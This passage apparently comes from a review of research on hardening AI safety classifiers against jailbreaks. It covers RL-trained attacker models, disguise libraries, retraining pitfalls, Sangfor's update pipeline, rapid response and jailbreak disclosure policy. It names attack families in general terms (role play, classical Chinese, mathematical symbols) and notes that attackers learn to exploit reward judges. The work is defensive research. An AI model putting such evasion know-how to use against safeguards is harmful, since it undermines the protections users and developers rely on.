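Newer methods let the attacker improve during training. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model writes several attempts, receives a reward for each that works, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. A widely used version called GRPO compares attempts at the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

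If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing. A defender that improves too quickly can therefore stop the attacker from improving. To address this, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker separately before training the two together.

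An attacker can also learn to exploit the model that assigns its rewards. *Peer Pressure* (2026) therefore uses one judge during training and a different one, built by another group from other data, to report results. Otherwise, the attack rate might fall just because the defender had learned the first judge's mistakes.

Much of this work trains the guarded model itself to refuse harmful requests. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacker still succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of the released models from two such methods, LSA and MAGIC. *DARWIN* instead trains a separate guard model. Its attacker, which isn't fine-tuned, keeps a growing library of disguises and discards near-duplicates. It tries disguises on each training prompt, harmful or harmless, until the current guard misclassifies the disguised version or the attacker runs out of attempts. The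 guard then trains on the disguised and original versions with equal weight.

The starting guard, Qwen3Guard, caught an average of 84.7% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. The table compares ways of generating the training attacks, each with the same budget and number of examples.

| Source of training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
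| Generated during training, 100 fixed disguises | 90.3% |
| Generated during training, 200 fixed disguises | 92.5% |
| Growing library, no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Growing library, with feedback from the guard | 95.0% |

Training on the fixed dataset removed about a third of Qwen3Guard's misses, and the full method removed about two thirds. This fits Wallace and colleagues' earlier finding that people write more useful data against a target that keeps changing. But the comparison covers only recall, so some of the difference could come from guards that flag more content overall, including harmless content.

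Testing on attack families left out of training gives better evidence about new threats. As the library grew from 50 disguises to 200, the success rate of unseen families fell from 54% to 26%. With the library fixed at 50, the rate was still 49% at the end of training. Greater variety in training clearly helped against unfamiliar attacks, although about a quarter of them still worked.

### How retraining goes wrong

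Retraining a classifier only on disguised harmful requests teaches it to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Qi and colleagues measured this effect by removing the harmless examples in two steps. The harmless half of JailbreakBench consists of innocent requests on sensitive topics, and PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Harmless prompts in training | JailbreakBench harmless flagged | PIQA flagged |
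|---|---|---|
| Disguised and plain | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Plain only | 41.0% | 18.5% |
| None | 75.0% | 41.8% |

Recall rose as these examples disappeared, so a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen the worst version. Even the best version flagged a fifth of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

Adding hard negatives doesn't help if their labels are unreliable. Anthropic's automated red teaming improved the classifiers in its first bounty, but Sharma and colleagues left that data out of the later chemical-weapons system. In early experiments, many of the supposedly harmless questions generated by the automated red teaming were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier.

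Transformations can also make labels wrong. A paraphrase may remove the dangerous detail from a request, which then enters the training set as a harmless prompt labelled harmful. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 disguised harmful prompts have become harmless in this way, and the training set has only 500 correctly labelled harmless prompts in the same disguises. If the classifier can't distinguish these two groups, it minimises its penalty by giving all 1,500 prompts a score of about 0.67, because two thirds of them are labelled harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag them all, even though they are harmless. A developer can look for such errors by having an unguarded model answer both the original and the transformed prompt. Sharma and colleagues did this for their test set and removed prompts whose answers no longer overlapped enough.

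The same check finds low-quality attacks, which don't get harmful information even from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on these can make a classifier worse. Quality also depends on how capable the generator is. Sangfor's pipeline failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data available, because the models writing the examples were weak in that language.

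When a generator repeats itself, the problem is harder to notice, since each example may be good on its own. *WildTeaming at Scale* measures repetition by averaging how often a method finds at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks in 30 tries. A method that always finds one attack but never a second would score 20%. Against the Vicuna model, AutoDAN, an older automated method, scored 19.4% and WildTeaming scored 88%. Their ordinary success rates were similar (AutoDAN's was 89%), so counting only successes would have made them look about equally useful.

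Finally, an old attack may start to work again, because training on new examples can overwrite what the classifier learned from earlier ones. The average detection rate can rise even when this happens. Suppose a new version's detection rate rises from 80% to 90% on 19 classes of attack and falls from 90% to 10% on one. Its average rises from 80.5% to 86%, but attackers will use the class that now works 90% of the time. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which rerun each known class of attack on every new version and report the results for each class separately.

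### Keeping a deployed classifier up to date

Sangfor's pipeline combines most of these precautions, and Ming and colleagues followed it through six updates to a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. An update begins when customers, testers or published research reveal a new threat, or when unfamiliar material turns up in the traffic. To find the latter, the system converts each conversation x to an embedding and calculates

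s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples.

One method keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, groups similar ones, and sends any group of at least 30 conversations to a person. This can reveal an ordinary-sounding topic that the policy should cover but the training data doesn't. The method would probably miss a rare weapons request, because fewer than 30 people may ever send one like it.

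Once a person has confirmed the threat, language models write equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If the threat is a new way to disguise requests, the models apply it to requests from ten categories of harm. If it is a new topic, every harmless example is also on that topic, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic. Another model then checks each label using instructions written for that threat.

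The system runs the deployed classifier eight times on each example. It keeps every example the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, and some of the easy ones. Keeping only the hard ones lowered F1 by eight or nine points, much as training only on questions that had fooled a model hurt performance in the question-answering study. But this mix of hard and easy examples performed only about as well as using everything (98.6 against 97.3 for one threat, and 98.4 against 98.5 for another), so its main benefit is a smaller training set.

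Each update trains a new model from the same starting point on all the data kept so far. The company releases it automatically if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The table shows F1 on traffic from each threat, in the order the threats entered training.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling | Role play | Mathematical symbols |
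|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| 6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Later updates didn't undo the gains on earlier threats, and performance on six general benchmarks hardly changed. But each update mostly improved detection of only the threat it targeted. After five updates, F1 on requests disguised with mathematical symbols had risen by only 11 points. It rose by another 28 once the training data included such requests. Qi and colleagues saw more transfer to unseen attacks, perhaps because they trained on up to 200 disguises, while Sangfor added one threat at a time.

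The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so a classifier could lose four points on an old threat at every update and still pass. Comparing each version with the best earlier one as well would prevent this. An operator would also need a separate limit on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

With the pipeline, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the pipeline dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It handles only single requests and single exchanges, so these results don't show how it would perform against multi-turn attacks. The company has a person confirm each threat, partly because someone could otherwise send misleading traffic to corrupt the next training set.

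### Rapid response from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of patching a classifier soon after an attack appears. They assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop it. For each of six attack strategies, they gave the defence a few successful examples and had a language model write 1,000 attempts in the same style for other harmful requests. They then tested the defence on new attacks that used the same strategy and on altered versions of the strategy that it had not seen.

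Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 on the generated attempts was the best of five defences. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three guarded models. Filters that search for character patterns also did well on the original attacks, but their performance fell much more on the altered ones.

Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but this result makes the method look a little better than it is. The fine-tuning data also included harmless WildChat prompts, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on, so the classifier became more familiar with that kind of traffic. An operator should also measure false alarms on prompts from another source.

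The generated variants were essential. When Peng and colleagues filled a training set of the same size by repeating the observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with only about 1.3% when they used new variants. Similarly, the seven remedies that reworked existing prompts did almost nothing for left-out datasets. Giving old examples more weight doesn't add the variation they lack. A more capable generator also helped, but less consistently than generating more variants.

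The altered attacks were still related to ones the classifier had seen, and nobody adapted them after the update. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew about the method might design attacks to evade it. They also say that rapid response suits harms that require many successful requests. An update the next day would be too late to prevent serious harm that takes only one answer.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) extended the idea with a classifier that detects unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. It reached its best performance on some template attacks after two updates, compared with four to six for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. More complex attacks took longer. Its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85% after the last update, so it appeared to forget little. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their two kinds of misinformation, it detected none of the prompts as unfamiliar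 and so never updated.

### Reports from outside researchers

If one example can be enough to block most variants of an attack, a single outside report is valuable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers often have nowhere safe to send one. According to their August 2026 account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence of chemical-weapons instructions, and received only an automated reply.

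The agreements have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before developers can block it would help attackers. The authors object that the restrictions continue after a jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even resolved vulnerabilities without permission. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Researchers who don't want to sign may post their findings online, which the agreements are meant to prevent.

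Google says it does not run such a programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attack from a few examples. The results from Peng and colleagues and from Sangfor support this where the classifier can recognise the attack from the text it already reads. For attacks that exploited missing context, Anthropic had to change the design of its system, which is closer to what Google describes. Reports of jailbreaks are useful in both cases, because without them the developer may not know which kind of fix is needed.

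The authors want developers to accept reports all year, publish their criteria for judging severity, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Anthropic already runs a channel like this for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. An open channel would attract weak and duplicate reports, so developers would need staff to check them.

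For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and host shared data for training classifiers. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. Gleave's organisation tests safeguards for AI companies and might benefit from such a scheme. Sharing still seems worthwhile for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because otherwise each company has to discover the same attack before it can train a classifier to stop it.
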